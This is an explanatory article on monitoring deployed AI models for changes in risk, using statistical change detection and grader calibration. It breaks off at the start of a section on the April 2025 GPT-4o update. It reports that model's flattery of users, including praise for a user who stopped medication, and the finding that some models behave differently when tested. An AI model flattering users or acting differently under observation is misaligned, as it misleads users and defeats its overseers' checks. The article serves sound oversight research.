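# Detecting when a deployed AI model's risk has changed after release

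## How a released model's risk can change

Before a company releases a large AI model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, it usually tests how dangerous the model could be. Testers check, for example, whether the model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how reliably it refuses such requests. The results inform the decision to release, but they describe the model only as it was when tested. Over the months or years that the public uses the model, the company may retrain it, rewrite its instructions or connect it to new tools, and outsiders may work out how to get more from it than the testers did. Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after its release, which includes detecting changes in its risk.

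### The parts of a deployed system

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual steps in a model's life as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Once the provider (the company that makes the model available) has frozen the weights, the model learns nothing from its conversations. A chatbot can still recall a user's name by looking it up in stored text and reading it along with the new message, but this doesn't change its weights. To improve the model, the provider collects feedback, fine-tunes a new version (trains the finished model further on a smaller set of data), tests it and replaces the old version. As far as the weights are concerned, a safety test therefore stays valid until the provider replaces the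 model.

Researchers are also working on continual learning, in which a model's weights would change while people use it. A test report would then start to go out of date as soon as people began using the model. The changes could also weaken the model's training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models.

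A model's weights do nothing without other software to run them. The provider puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it prompts, memory, tools and repeated attempts at a task. The tools may let it search the web, run code or send email. Safety filters are separate programs that block some requests before they reach the model and some replies before they reach the user. A router may pick which of several models answers, and a budget limits the computing time for each answer. People use the system through an app or, if they are developers, through an endpoint, which is an address where a provider serves one named model to paying customers' programs.

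*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) groups the possible changes after release into three layers. The model layer includes retraining and quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save computing. The system layer includes prompts, filters, tools, routing and computing budgets. The surface layer includes differences between a provider's chatbot and its endpoint, and a switch of model in the middle of a conversation. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer, although many changes happen in the system around the model.

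### The five parts of a risk profile

A model's risk profile combines what it can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards hold, what it can access, and how widely people use it. Ordinary product decisions affect all of these. Several examples in this section come from The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the AI policy website of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.

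Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do so. Anthropic raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability modestly by letting it write longer replies, which allowed it to do tasks that need a single long answer. Propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. OpenAI changed this by accident with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. When a user said they had stopped taking medication, the updated model responded with praise. It had become more likely to flatter users, which required no new ability. OpenAI withdrew the update.

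A model's safeguards can change when its host changes. Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI's models behind a content filter that is on by default, but Abraham and Bucknall found no such filter on OpenAI's own endpoint. A business that moves from Azure to OpenAI's endpoint therefore loses a layer of protection while using the same model. Reach grew when the French company Mistral added web search to its assistant Le Chat. Breadth of use grew when Google DeepMind released its Gemini app for iPhones, which required no change to the model.

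Because these parts compound, a filter that lets through one dangerous request in ten thousand is a minor problem in a product with a few hundred users but may fail daily in one with a hundred million. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues similarly say in the International AI Safety Report 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, that the impact of a given level of capability on society also depends on where people deploy it, how they use it and how others respond.

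### A changed model, changed surroundings, or an overtaken estimate

Suppose a provider searches its usage logs (records of requests, replies and tool actions) and finds that twice as many people got working attack code from its model this week as last week. The provider may have swapped in retrained weights that refuse less often. It may have kept the same weights but loosened a filter or added a tool that runs code. Or the provider may have changed nothing, and a user may have posted a prompt that others are now copying. In that last case, the model could already produce the code when it was released, and the pre-release risk estimate was too low.

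A risk estimate can be too low because the testers missed something they could have found with the methods of the day, or because somebody later invented a better method. Both reasons concern elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computing time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) noted that users, who far outnumber a test team, bring more creativity to the task, and that new tools, prompting techniques and fine-tuning add to what they can draw out. It recommended a light repeat of the risk assessment at regular intervals, such as every three months, to account for new techniques, and another before each large update.

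The remedy depends on why the risk changed. If retraining or a loosened filter raised the risk, the provider can withdraw the new weights or restore the filter. If the risk estimate no longer holds even though the model hasn't changed, going back to an earlier version won't help, because it has the same weakness. The provider has to add a safeguard, remove the model's access to a tool or restrict who may use the model.

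Repeating the pre-release tests helps identify why a model's risk has changed. If results on the bare model, without filters or a system prompt, differ beyond chance variation, this suggests a change in the weights or in the numerical format in which the provider runs them. Results on the full product can also differ because its prompts, filters or tools have changed. If both sets of results match the old ones within chance variation, a likely explanation is a better method of eliciting the model's capabilities, which the old tests cannot detect because they use only the old methods. A provider can make both comparisons, but an outside auditor can usually reach a closed model only through its endpoint. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that with this access they cannot tell a changed model from a changed deployment.

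A company's revised risk estimate often reflects both new evidence about released models and the development of new ones. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment (harmful behaviour that nobody intended) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It pointed to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Evidence from use had made the earlier estimate out of date, but Anthropic had also built newer models since then, so the revision does not show how much the risk of any one released model had changed. Not all companies have a set procedure for responding to such evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind promises to update its list of risk areas and capability thresholds at least once a year, but does not describe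 how a risk discovered after release would lead it to revise its analysis of how harm could occur.

### Why behaviour is a poor proxy for risk

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* that use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit emerged subtly, and no failing test or jump in a training measurement pointed to its cause. It came from training an optional "Nerdy" personality with a reward signal for good answers that happened to favour creature metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

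Tracking word frequencies would have raised a strong alarm, and correctly, because the model had changed, although mentioning goblins in an answer is harmless. Such alarms still shouldn't be ignored altogether, because a faulty reward could spread a harmful habit in the same way. They show only that something changed, so a test for a particular danger is needed to establish whether the change matters.

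Monitoring can also miss a rise in risk, which is the worse failure. Most users never ask for help with an attack, so a gain in dangerous capability may not show up in everyday conversations. A new tool or ten million new users can raise the risk without changing the model's replies to a fixed set of questions. The AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* relays the report's finding that some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in the two. Steady test results from such a model are weaker evidence of steady behaviour.

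Even capability tests can miss a difference between models if they stop too early. EdgeBench, a set of tasks that ByteDance introduced in July 2026, measures how quickly AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) improve at a task after deployment. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, ByteDance picked tasks on which older and newer models do about equally well at the first attempt, and found that the newer models then learn much faster and that learning speed doubles every three months. An auditor who scored only first attempts at those tasks could fail to notice that a newer model had replaced an older one.

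### Announced and unannounced changes

A provider planning an update has both the old and new versions and can compare them before release, though it may not always do so thoroughly. The Future Society examined 143 updates in the changelogs (public lists of changes) of Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI from October 2023 to January 2025. It judged that 61.1% could increase systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm, through new features, stronger capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security. On average, updated models scored 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning than at their first release.

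The Future Society judges that updates "mostly avoid" oversight and comprehensive assessments, but it doesn't count how many came with a risk assessment. The 61.1% also needs careful reading because it counts updates that could raise the risk, including an iPhone app. The Future Society wants full assessments only for updates that add capabilities, features or platforms, and lighter ones or none for minor improvements. These views are its own, not the OECD's.

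Outsiders have to detect an unannounced change from its effects. Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it materially affects what users experience and the provider has not publicly disclosed it. They scored nine providers on what an outsider can learn. Eight keep a public changelog, but only two of the nine flag changes relevant to safety. A model can also change while its name stays the same. Over nineteen months, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered programs ten documented releases of its chat model under the name "deepseek-chat".

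None of the nine gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering them is the one used in the published safety tests. For instance, OpenAI's endpoint offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but its safety report on GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying which dated version produced the results. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that nothing in it has changed.

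One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The scores cover only public disclosure, so a provider with a low score may still have run its own tests, and seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results. A provider also has a large advantage over outsiders because it knows when it has changed its own product, but it can still miss an effect of the change, as happened with the goblins. When a new method makes a risk estimate out of date, no one announces it unless the person who found the method publishes it.

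### The state of monitoring in 2025 and 2026

The broadest survey of the field is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4 (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It groups findings from three workshops and a staff review of 87 papers into six kinds of monitoring. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held the workshops in April and May 2025. The first two brought together 33 federal officials and 26 outside experts, and 157 people attended the third, a meeting of NIST's AI Consortium.

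| Kind of monitoring | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operational | Whether its infrastructure gives consistent service |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, including its transparency and the quality of its output |
| Security | Where attacks or misuse could succeed |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and other rules |
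| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects, such as those on human flourishing |

A change in a model's risk profile can fall under several of these categories at once. A capability gain falls under functionality, a weakened filter falls under security, and a jump in the number of users may show up only under large-scale impacts. A company that assigns each category to a separate team could record every part of a change without ever considering them together.

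The NIST study lists detecting drift as a barrier to monitoring functionality. Drift can mean a decline in the system's performance or a shift in the data it receives. Shifts in the data can be misleading, since usage logs can look different simply because people have started asking about different things. Participants also doubted that anyone had recorded baselines for comparison, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. The correct answers needed to check a live system's output often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist. If a system runs on many machines, its logs may be scattered among them.

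Rao and colleagues report a more general lack of trusted guidelines and standards for choosing monitoring tools and deciding what to measure. One participant was unsure what the plan was after someone detected an anomaly. These are opinions, and staff took notes on them but did not record the sessions. The literature search stopped at June 2025. The study is good evidence of what practitioners felt they lacked at that time, but it does not measure how often monitoring succeeds or fails.

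It leaves several questions open, including how often to re-evaluate a released model and what should trigger a re-evaluation. Any numerical trigger has to balance missed changes against false alarms. Factory engineers faced this problem long before AI and handled it with control charts, which plot a repeated measurement and raise an alarm when a reading crosses a set limit.

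## Control charts and the price of false alarms

Suppose a provider wants to know whether its chatbot has become more willing to help with harmful requests. Each day it randomly samples 400 of the chatbot's replies to risky requests. An automated grader, also a language model, marks a reply as bad if it gives help the chatbot should have refused. Normally 1% of the replies are bad, or about four a day. One night the rate doubles to 2%, or about eight a day. That night is the change point, the moment when the process behind a series of measurements changes.

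The provider sees only the daily counts, which vary by chance. Even at the normal rate, about one day in 20 has eight or more bad replies, and after the doubling about one day in ten still has four or fewer. The provider therefore needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Two averages measure how well a rule works. The average run length is the mean time until a false alarm, and the detection delay is the mean time from a real change to the alarm. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm increases both.

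The first calculations below assume that the grader makes no mistakes, the replies are independent, and the provider knows the normal rate exactly. All three assumptions can fail in real monitoring, and each failure adds days to the time it takes to detect a change.

### A limit on each day's count

The simplest rule is the Shewhart chart, which the American engineer Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s. It compares each day's count with a fixed limit, usually three standard deviations above the mean. Here the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is the square root of 400 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.99. The limit is therefore 9.97, so 10 or more bad replies in a day raise an alarm.

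If the counts followed a normal distribution, they would exceed the limit by chance on 0.135% of days, or about once in 740 days. But counts of rare events are skewed, because they can't fall below zero and occasionally run high. The exact (binomial) probability of 10 or more bad replies is 0.78%, which means a false alarm about every 128 days, almost six times as often as under the normal approximation.

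Once the rate has doubled, each day has a 28% chance of reaching 10, so the mean delay is about 3.5 days, counting the day of the alarm. Raising the limit to 12 increases the time between false alarms to nearly 1,200 days, but it also increases the mean delay to about nine days.

The chart is slow at that setting because it treats each day separately. Four days in a row with eight or nine bad replies would not trigger even the lower limit, although an unchanged system has less than one chance in 300,000 of producing such a run on any given four days. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) call this "information loss" in their survey, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*. They add that the Shewhart chart is still the best rule for maximising the chance of an alarm at the moment of the change.

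### Adding up the evidence

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that keeps the evidence from earlier days. It is called the CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each day receives a score that compares two explanations of the count: how probable it would be if the rate had risen to 2%, and how probable it would be at the normal 1%. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For x bad replies out of 400 it is

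x × ln(0.02/0.01) + (400 − x) × ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.703x − 4.06

Six or more bad replies give a positive score and five or fewer a negative one. The chart adds each score to a running total, and whenever the total would fall below zero it restarts from zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 0.703x − 4.06)

Without the restart, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total that later positive scores would have to cancel, delaying the alarm after a real change. At the normal rate the score averages −1.25 a day, so the total stays near zero. After the rate doubles, the score averages +1.57 and the total climbs. If the first four days after the change bring 7, 9, 8 and 10 bad replies, the total rises to about 0.9, 3.1, 4.7 and 7.7. With the alarm limit, h, set at 6.91, the alarm comes on the fourth day, although none of the four counts crosses a Shewhart limit of 12.

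The value 6.91 comes from a guarantee that a limit of h gives an average run length of at least e^h, since e^6.91 is just over 1,000 days. A betting example shows why the guarantee holds. While the rate is still 1%, the ratio of the two probabilities averages 1, so multiplying a stake by the ratio each day is a fair game. Suppose a gambler stakes a new dollar every morning and leaves all the earlier stakes in play. After n days the gambler has put in n dollars and, because the game is fair, holds n dollars on average. The CUSUM total is the logarithm of the largest stake, or zero if every stake has shrunk below a dollar. At an alarm, therefore, one stake has grown to at least e^h dollars. Because the game is fair, the gambler must have put in at least that much on average by then, which takes at least e^h days on average at a dollar a day. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*,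 prove a much more general version of this result.

The delay is roughly h divided by the mean daily score after the change. That mean is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one, and it measures the average evidence per day. Here it is 1.57, so the delay is about 6.91/1.57, or 4.4 days.

Both figures are off in practice because the total usually jumps past the limit instead of landing on it. The true delay is closer to five days, and the run length is several thousand days instead of the guaranteed 1,000.

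| Rule | Mean days between false alarms | Mean days to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, 10 or more | 128 | 3.5 |
| Shewhart, 12 or more | 1,177 | 9.1 |
| CUSUM, limit of 6.91 | At least 1,000 | About 4.4 to 5 |

Reducing false alarms on a CUSUM adds little detection delay, as long as the change is large. The delay grows with the logarithm of the guaranteed time between false alarms, so doubling that time adds only about 11 hours.

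*KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring for models that predict the risk of disease, shows the same trade-off on less tidy data. The researchers ran a CUSUM 48 times, three times for each of 16 diseases, and inserted an artificial shift at the 20th of 40 time windows. With the lowest limit, the chart caught 41 of the 48 shifts, half of them in the first window, but it also raised 59 false alarms. Doubling the limit cut the false alarms to 11, but the chart then caught 38 shifts, with a median lag of two windows. All 59 false alarms at the lowest limit came from 11 of the runs. An average run length can hide this kind of clustering, where a few badly fitted charts raise false alarms repeatedly while most may raise none.

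### What the optimality theorems assume

Page devised the CUSUM rule by intuition, and Lorden (1971) later gave it a theoretical justification. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* set up what is still the standard problem, which is to find the rule with the shortest worst-case mean delay among those that meet a required minimum average run length. The worst case is the combination of change time and preceding data that makes the mean delay longest. Lorden proved that the CUSUM is asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of its delay to the best possible delay approaches one as the required run length grows. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, this was the first optimality result for the worst-case problem. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal.

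If the assumptions hold, no other method of analyzing the same 400 grades will beat the CUSUM in the worst case. So to detect a doubling much faster, the provider has to collect more evidence each day, by grading more replies or by choosing requests on which a change would show more clearly.

However, the assumptions are strict. The observations must be independent and follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. A provider can usually estimate the first distribution but rarely knows the second, because it can't predict how much worse a faulty update will make the model.

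*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the point in a reply where a model starts making things up as a change point. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the shortest delay possible in theory is about 1.3 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In practice, a CUSUM whose scores came from a trained model instead of known probabilities took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught. A simpler detector that scored each token separately took 31.

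### Small changes, rare harms and many charts

A smaller change takes much longer to detect than a doubling. If the rate of bad replies rises only from 1% to 1.2%, an average day of 400 replies provides about a twentieth as much evidence as it would after a doubling. A CUSUM designed for this smaller change needs about 91 days to detect it, with the same guarantee of 1,000 days between false alarms. The Shewhart chart with a limit of 12 would take about 266 days.

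A CUSUM can miss changes smaller than the one it was designed for. The CUSUM in the example scores each day against a 2% rate, and its total tends upwards only if the true rate exceeds about 1.44%. At 1.2%, the total still drifts back to zero, and an alarm would be largely luck. The provider therefore has to decide on the smallest change worth detecting before building the chart. It can also run several charts at once, each designed for a different size of change.

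Changes in the rate of rare harms are even harder to detect. Suppose one reply in 100,000 gives serious help with a weapon, and the rate doubles to two in 100,000. Detecting this takes about 1.8 million graded replies, which would include about 36 bad ones instead of the usual 18. At 400 replies a day, collecting them would take more than 12 years. Getting enough replies is a bigger obstacle than the cost of grading them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a study of how to monitor AI products with AI graders, puts the price of one grading by a strong model at $0.00156, so 1.8 million gradings would cost about $2,800. A provider with heavy traffic could grade that many in days, but a small provider or an outside auditor may never see enough replies.

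A provider may also want many charts at once, for different harms, languages, products and groups of users. A change confined to one group can disappear in the overall average, as can the effect of a new version that reaches only part of the traffic. Li tested a drop in quality that affected one topic on one grading criterion. A single monitor for all topics missed the drop in every run, even when the strong grader scored 30% of the items, while a monitor that tracked the topics separately detected it on the same budget.

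With 200 independent charts, each guaranteed only 1,000 days between false alarms, a false alarm could come every five days. Staff who investigate one after another and find nothing may start to ignore them. Raising every chart's limit by ln(200), or about 5.3, restores a guarantee of 1,000 days for the whole set. The higher limits also slow detection, especially of small changes. The delay grows from 4.4 days to 7.8 for a doubling, and from 91 days to about 161 for a rise from 1% to 1.2%. If each chart uses 400 replies a day, 200 charts require 80,000 gradings a day.

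### When the baseline is unknown, moving or dependent

The calculations so far assume the provider knows that the normal rate is exactly 1%. In practice, it has to estimate the rate, for instance from the first 30 days after release. With 12,000 replies in that time, about 120 of them bad, the estimate has a margin of error of roughly 0.18 percentage points either way, so the true rate could easily be close to 1.2%. If it is, the Shewhart chart with a limit of 10 will raise a false alarm about every 41 days instead of every 128, even though the rate hasn't changed since release.

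The normal rate can also move for harmless reasons, such as school holidays or a news story that leads people to ask about new subjects. Engineers often track a moving rate with an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). Each day's new average combines, say, 20% of today's count with 80% of yesterday's average, so today counts for 20%, yesterday for 16%, and the day before for 12.8%. Engineers can also plot the EWMA itself as a control chart. In the example, the average has a standard deviation of 0.66, so a three-standard-deviation limit is about 6 bad replies a day instead of 10. This makes the EWMA chart better than a Shewhart chart at finding small, lasting shifts.

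An engineer can also use the EWMA as the baseline and raise an alarm only when today's count is far above the recent average. This prevents alarms about slow seasonal movements, but it also hides slow increases in risk. Suppose the bad rate rises gradually from 1% to 2% over 400 days. An average that gives today's count a weight of 5% would lag behind the expected daily count by only 0.2 bad replies, so the chart would probably never show the increase. A provider that lets its baseline move should therefore also compare current results with a fixed reference, such as the rate at release.

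Dependence between replies can make the chart even less reliable. People who want a harmful answer often try several times. In an extreme case, the 400 replies come from 40 users who each made the same request ten times and got the same kind of answer each time. The average is still four bad replies a day, but they arrive in blocks of ten. A single block crosses the Shewhart limit, so the chart would raise a false alarm about every three days. The provider can avoid this by sampling one reply per user or by grading whole conversations as single items.

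Yao Xie's *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this problem central to monitoring chatbots. Xie, a co-author of the 2021 survey, argues that providers should monitor a history of interactions, in which each prompt may depend on earlier replies, tool results and user feedback. The provider scores each completed interaction on one property, such as reliability or safety, and looks for a change in how that score behaves given everything that came before. Xie also points to recent work on teams of AI agents, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn and drift. The article presents an argument and reports no experiments, so it leaves open how well such charts would perform on real traffic.

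#### Guarantees with weaker assumptions

E-detectors, the method of Shin and colleagues, address part of this problem. They keep the gambler's fair bets but don't need an exact description of normal behaviour. It is enough for the provider to commit to a claim such as "whatever has happened so far, the expected bad rate for the next day is at most 1.2%". A suitable bet multiplies the stake each day by

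1 + 80 × (share of bad replies − 0.012)

With 400 replies in a day, x of them bad, the stake is multiplied by 0.04 + 0.2x. Four bad replies shrink it to 84%, and eight increase it by 64%. As long as the claim is true, the bet doesn't make money on average, even if the replies within a day come in clumps. Raising an alarm when the largest stake reaches 1,000 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 days.

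Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. Their baseline was that the team lost by at least one point on average, and they looked for a rise to an average winning margin of more than one point. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With the run length set at a minimum of 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

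Weaker assumptions lead to a longer delay. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, derive the shortest possible delay when the baseline is known only to belong to some set of distributions. It is the logarithm of the run length divided by the divergence between the new distribution and the baseline in the set that is hardest to tell apart from it. If the provider knows only that the normal rate is 1.2% or less, the hardest case is 1.2%. The shortest possible delay for detecting a 2% rate is then about 7.7 days, compared with 4.4 when the provider knows that the baseline is 1%. The simple bet above, which also doesn't assume independence, would take about 16 days. Bets that adapt to the data can be faster, but some of the added delay is unavoidable.

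Conformal test martingales are a related method that can be used when even an upper bound on the normal rate is hard to state. The provider gives each new item a "strangeness" score and ranks it among the scores of earlier items. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a gambler who bets that the ranks will bunch at one end is unlikely to win much. The method raises an alarm if the gambler's wealth grows by a factor of c. However long the monitoring lasts, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/c. This is stronger than a guarantee about the average run length, under which a false alarm will come eventually. However, Shin and colleagues note that under such a guarantee, the delay in detecting a change typically grows the longer the system has run before the change.

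The standard version of the method assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Any shift in what users ask can break that assumption and raise an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces such alarms by reweighting the earlier items to match a mild shift in the inputs. The paper illustrates this with simulated data on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The method adapted without an alarm when the patients became somewhat younger, but raised one when they became much older than those in the training data. It also raised an alarm when the link between age and illness changed, as it might if a new microbe affected children severely. In that case, a second monitor that looked only at the patients' ages raised no alarm, so the researchers could tell that the problem was in the model's predictions and not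 in who the patients were.

A chatbot's provider would also like to distinguish new kinds of requests from new kinds of replies. But the method needs the correct outcome for each case, which a hospital eventually learns and a chatbot's provider often does not. Xie also considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models, since users adapt to earlier replies and updates change later ones. Xie suggests that an alarm could trigger recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a particular feature. The provider may also have to withdraw old guarantees until it has re-established them for the new conditions.

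### When the grader makes mistakes or changes

Automated graders make errors, which make changes in risk harder to detect even when the error rates are constant. Suppose the grader catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones. If the true bad rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the share of replies flagged rises from about 1.4% to about 2.3%. That is an increase of only about two thirds, so the CUSUM takes about seven days to detect the change instead of 4.4.

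For the rare harm in the earlier example, the same grader would be almost useless on its own. If one reply in 100,000 is bad, it would wrongly flag about 500 good replies for every bad one that exists. These false flags would obscure the doubling so much that detecting it would take roughly 860 million graded replies instead of 1.8 million. The provider could reduce that to about two million by having people check every flagged reply, about 10,000 in total.

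A change in the grader is worse, because it can look exactly like a change in the model. If an update raises the share of good replies that the grader wrongly flags from 0.5% to 1.5%, the flagged rate rises from 1.4% to 2.4%, slightly more than it would if the model's rate of bad replies had doubled. Graders are often commercial models reached through an endpoint, so another company may change them without notice. A more lenient grader can also hide a real deterioration.

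Li proposes a remedy similar to laboratory calibration. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of "anchor" items, and the current grader re-scores a random anchor at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so if the grader's scores on them move away from the human labels, the grader must have changed. A second e-process accumulates evidence of such a change. If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the verdict is that the grader changed; otherwise, it is that the product did.

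Li tested this on two public sets of about 1,500 human-rated items each, one of assistant replies and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change at the 300th, and Li repeated every test 60 times. When the grader moved from one version of Google's Gemini to another that scored slightly more generously, the method identified the change in all 60 runs on the first set and in 50 of 60 on the second. In a more demanding test, Li instructed the same model to grade more strictly, which made the product seem to get worse. With 200 anchors and an anchor check after every fifth item, the method correctly attributed the apparent decline to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the first set and in all 120 on the second.

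The result depends heavily on having enough anchors. In an experiment with an artificial grader shift, Li used only 50 anchors and checked one after every 20 items. The product monitor usually reacted first, and the method wrongly attributed the shift to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first set. When the grader and product change at about the same time, the method by design reports only the grader change. Even at the better setting, it missed 17 of 60 real product changes on the first set. Checking anchors and grading a sample of the traffic cost about 64% as much as having the strong grader score everything.

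In the same paper, Li warns that many teams compare a rolling average with the baseline after every new observation and raise an alarm whenever the difference is "significant at 5%". That 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single test. When Li repeated the test at every step on the first dataset, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams that never changed. In the streams that did change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change. A classical relative of the CUSUM with a properly calibrated limit kept false alarms to 8%, but it detected the generous grader in only 8% of runs on that dataset.

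### Deaths among a doctor's patients

After Harold Shipman's arrest in 1998, statisticians used such charts to ask when his patients' death rate alone could have raised an alarm. Shipman, an English general practitioner (GP), had killed patients with injections of diamorphine over more than two decades. By early 2004, a public inquiry had identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applies a close relative of the CUSUM to deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997. Like the CUSUM, the test adds up evidence over time, here by comparing deaths with the number expected for such patients. With reasonable limits, it could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and on which doctors served as the comparison. For heart surgery on infants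 at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, an alarm could have come after the publication of a national surgical register for 1991. The results of a London team that performed heart surgery on adults showed no significant deviation.

The earlier date for Shipman was theoretical because, as Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) point out in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, nobody had data on GPs' death rates at the time. They also ask how many innocent doctors would have set off the same alarm. To find out, the inquiry commissioned a pilot study from Imperial College London, which covered 1,009 GPs from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after the researchers adjusted for patients' ages, so they widened the charts' allowance for differences they couldn't measure. They also took the number of doctors into account when choosing the limits.

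Twelve of the 1,009 GPs, including Shipman, crossed the limit. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. If the same share of the more than 27,000 GPs in England and Wales had crossed it, investigators would have had over 300 doctors to look into. A more sensitive limit flagged 33 of the 1,009, again including Shipman. *Following Shipman*, the pilot study's report, estimates that this limit would catch 97% of doctors whose patients' death rate really was raised by the specified amount, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

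According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into baby deaths at a Chester hospital, Shipman's alarm in the pilot fell about 18 months before anyone raised concerns about him. According to the same evidence, the alarm would have shown only that his figures stood out and that the usual explanation did not fit, not that he was a murderer. Spiegelhalter and Best also recommend using the charts for screening, with a cautious investigation in stages after each signal. A provider whose chart shows a jump in harmful replies similarly has to rule out both a new mix of requests and a changed grader before it blames the model.

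Medical AI has been slow to adopt this kind of monitoring. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They describe current checks as manual and sporadic, and they want monitoring methods with stated error rates. They propose separate tests, one for whether the patient population or the link between symptoms and illness has changed at all, and one for whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance on medical grounds. Keeping these tests separate on a control chart would prevent a harmless change from setting off an emergency alarm.

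Most of the tests that Dolin and colleagues list compare one sample from before release with one from after it. Repeating such a test every day would run into the problem that Li measured, so daily monitoring needs the sequential versions, which they also recommend. The obstacle they stress most is the shortage of correct answers to check the model against, which the NIST report also lists. They leave out language models, arguing that monitoring is still unsolved even for models that only predict a diagnosis or a risk.

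## A retrained model: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a retrained version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was more likely to flatter users. This fault, called sycophancy, includes agreeing with users whether or not they are right. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, then published a detailed account of how it had trained and tested it. Employees later told reporters how the company had decided to release the update.

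### From rollout to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle and made no formal announcement, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Staff spent the next two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback.

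Complaints started right away. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe a user who jokingly asked ChatGPT about a plan to open a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. Fortune reported a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet".

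OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday 27 April. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, which was much faster than replacing the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which confirmed the rollback on Tuesday, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Measured from the end of the rollout, the detection delay was about two days, and the faulty version remained in use for about four.

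### How OpenAI built the update

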